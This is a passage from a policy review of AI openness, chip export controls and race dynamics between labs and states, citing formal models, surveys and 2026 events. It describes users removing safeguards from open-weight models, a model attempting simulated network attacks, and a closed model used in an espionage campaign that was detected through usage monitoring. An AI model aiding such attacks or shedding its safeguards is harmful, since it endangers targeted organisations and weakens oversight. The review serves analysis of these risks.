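|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher |
| Staged | Larger versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
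| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Each step towards openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, and harder for the developer to control misuse. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, large companies increasingly closed their most powerful language models.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models should be kept closed, at least at first. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, and that current models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it (train it further) to add dangerous abilities, and the developer can't recall it. Publishing the source code of ordinary software helps defenders find and fix faults, but faults in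 AI models take longer to research and are harder to fix, and malicious users have no reason to install the fix. Seger and colleagues recommended staged release for the most capable models, with supervised access for researchers and auditors.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible and that users can remove safeguards, but they argue for assessing marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. Measuring it means identifying a specific threat and the existing risk and defences, then showing what the model adds and how easily people could defend against it. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not done this. They also listed benefits of open models, such as wider choice over how models behave, more competition and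 independent research.

Much of the disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to characterise the marginal risk, which doesn't show that the risk is small. Seger and colleagues think a developer should show that release is safe beforehand, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. If releases come every few months and each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one available, every release can also pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk grows.

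### Open-weight models in 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models partly for commercial reasons. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which helps Chinese companies sell to foreign customers. Releasing the weights also lets developers that are short of chips rely on other companies to supply the computing power. ABC News reports that some American users see models such as Kimi K3 as cheaper and more efficient than American ones.

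The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, but its agencies now describe the leading Chinese ones as products of illicit extraction. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. China's foreign ministry says it favours AI development that is "open, inclusive, universally beneficial".

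*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the best recent evidence on risk, a British and American government test of Kimi K3. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

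This is close to the comparison Kapoor and colleagues asked for, but the testers measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their safeguards. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past those safeguards and avoid detection. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Keeping the model closed didn't prevent the campaign, but it allowed Anthropic to discover it by monitoring use, which nobody could do with an attacker running K3 on private machines.

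The strongest new evidence that downloadable models have benefits comes from an American decision in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in this way, which worries Seger and colleagues but is the main attraction of such models for these users.

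### Chip export controls

The United States has tried to slow the spread mainly through hardware, where a few companies control several chokepoints. NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which print the finest circuits, and ASML depends on lenses from Carl Zeiss in Germany. In Maas's list, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron hold 93% of the market for the main type of memory chip. American rules can apply to many foreign suppliers because their products rely on American technology.

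The main changes to the chip rules up to the end of 2025 were:

- **October 2022:** the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and of equipment for making advanced chips. NVIDIA then sold China the H800, which had slower links between chips.
- **October 2023:** new rules covered the H800 too, and NVIDIA designed a weaker chip, the H20.
- **December 2024:** the department added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
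- **January 2025:** the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.
- **April to December 2025:** the Trump administration blocked the H20, allowed it again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

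The order to Anthropic in June 2026 applied export controls to access to a model, a much broader use of the same powers.

The best evidence that the chip controls had an effect comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the first set of rules, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Smuggling and rented computers abroad weaken the controls further.

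A short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. A chip shortage may also reduce the number of experiments a company can run and customers it can serve more than it lowers the company's best score. The shortage gives companies a reason to distil, since copying a rival's answers saves computing power.

Two Cold War examples in Maas's review suggest how such controls can fail. American restrictions on powerful computers could not keep up with improvements in hardware. Restrictions on encryption were relaxed in the late 1990s, partly because open-source software had already spread it. Controls on model weights could fail in the same way. Chips are easier to restrict as long as China has no equivalent of ASML's best machines.

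Cost alone is enough to hold back most other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They conclude that smaller states can realistically run and adapt other countries' models, but not train their own at the leaders' pace.

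## Evidence on races between labs and between states

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster, or to take less care, because being first is an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Maas cites, sets out the basic argument. A company sure of being first has reasons to invest in safety, because safer products sell better and accidents can lead to lawsuits. Competition can lead it to invest less than those reasons would justify. The later evidence comes from formal models, an experiment, a survey of experts and the recent conduct of companies and governments.

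### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published the paper in 2016. The model has four main ingredients:

- **Capability (*c*)** is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
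- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
- **Information** is what teams know about capabilities: nothing, only their own, or everyone's.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

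Suppose there are two teams, both *µ* and *e* are 1, and neither team knows any capabilities. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. Neither team can benefit from changing its safety when this gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*) = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

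The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for that case and three variations:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

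In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. More teams generally increase the danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Distillation and leaks would therefore make the leader less careful if they shortened its lead. Today's companies are closest to this case because they publish test scores, though they keep some stronger models private.

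The model leaves out governments, customers and any chance to change course after seeing what a rival does. Maas lists later models that fill some of these gaps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined information in races between countries, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examined how the price of computing affects spending on safety. Bova and colleagues built an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance.

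### Gan's model of frontier labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asked how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

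More capable models and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from each. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, while finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with a third if all three are level.

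A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule the required reduction is *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a racing lab it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards speed, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three labs, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the sum is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that would benefit the labs as a group.

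| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

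In Gan's model, complete openness works as well as a common rule. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and each lab has to consider the full danger of its research. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result on information, because their teams learn how capable their rivals are without gaining those capabilities. Real open releases are far from Gan's ideal, because developers publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also use the findings.

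The model's weak point is *κ*, which represents how strongly the market rewards speed. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that produces this share rather than measuring it. The model therefore shows how large the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this hard, but not whether they will. Halving *κ* reduces the research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. If the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* produces the assumed 50% share.

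The 75% is also an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he started from 25% instead, a common rule reduced the risk to 3.8%, so the benefit fell from 69 percentage points to 21. The 69-month takeoff also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's computing power would exceed its total at the start.

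The comparison between restraint by one lab and a rule for everyone is more useful than any of the percentages, because it gives a careful company a reason to ask for regulation instead of stopping alone.

### A race between paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

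In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round, and the player in front at the end won 100 points.

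Choosing Unsafe was risky only for a player who won or tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

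The results about competition come from later, exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analysis, this raised the odds by about 80% for a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But that effect was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared or reversed if the participant's own last choice had been Unsafe. The title's claim about falling behind is therefore stronger than the evidence for it, though there is better evidence that people copy an opponent's risky choices.

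A paid game can show how people respond to a rival under known rules, but not how often AI companies cut corners, because the researchers chose the rewards that made the Unsafe option attractive. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also doesn't measure the effect of competition itself. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm competitors and the public. Unlike the players, companies also have boards, regulators and months to decide.

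### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The experts judged 24 risks for the next five years, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to gain an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

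It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued as they were. This fell to 7% if they adopted practical, cost-effective precautions, one of the largest falls for any risk.

These figures are averages of expert opinion. The survey also defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. The fall to 7% suggests that experts think policy can reduce the risk from racing, but each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be.

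### How the companies have behaved

Companies have continued to race, as Ajeya Cotra expected in the essay Maas cites. Anthropic and OpenAI each released several leading models in 2026. But some of their staff and leaders have also asked for limits, which fits less well with the naive safety efforts she described.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

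In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and that it give government the power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. The charge is plausible, because a large company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small one, and a rule that slows everyone can protect whoever is ahead. But a company that sincerely feared a race would also ask for a rule that binds its rivals, for the reason Gan gives,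 so the proposals alone aren't enough to establish Amodei's motives. American companies would also lose much of their lead if a waiting period applied only to them, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution, because it meant giving up a planned release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a company will hold back a product under competitive pressure, but not that it will slow its research.

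The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also does not limit the pace of research. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors.

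Gan expects the Accord to reduce risk without slowing the race. If every racing lab in his model spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but capability research rises to 75% of computing power. The model doesn't cover how well auditors do their work, which may matter more in practice. Cotra was therefore right about speed. Her view of safety now looks too pessimistic in at least one case, the shelved model, though much of the evidence about how careful the companies are still comes from their own tests.

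### The United States and China

American officials talk about both winning and cooperating. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His government has also agreed to talks with China.

The United States and China held official AI talks in 2024, then none for about two years, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two presidents could agree on "a one-page document". By then, delays had prevented a separate round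 of AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington.

The visit produced agreements on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that China's calls the technology AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

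Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A channel for communicating about incidents could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government has promised to slow AI development.

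### Critics and defenders of the "arms race" label

Maas sorts criticism of the phrase "AI arms race" into three kinds. Some critics object to the definition, because little of the competition between states over AI is about weapons and most of it concerns industry, supply chains, science and prestige. Others doubt the evidence that states are racing. A third group, including Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018, warns that the language is risky, because a government that believes it is in a race may start acting that way.

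Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, develop the last two objections, arguing that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), at least in public, and that neither country has the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story about such a race. Technology companies did much of the lobbying, and they benefit if the government sees regulation as helping China.

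A state could keep a superintelligence programme secret, so China's public silence is weak evidence that it has none. Chinese developers are also clearly competing to match the best American models. But companies can compete for customers without their government seeking military dominance, and the policies that suit one kind of competition may not suit the other.

People who believe the race is real often argue that the safest course is to win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the country time to spend on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is large, partly supports him. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration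 would do so. A lead of a few months would also leave little time for safety work.

In *Racing toward clarity* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AGI could be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgements that lead to war. They accept that this is possible but think a race could cause war before any such benefit appeared. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI, so each side might overestimate its own strength. Each might also fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, such as the ability to find and destroy its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. But a government that wrongly believed its weapons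 were vulnerable could be quicker to use them in a crisis.
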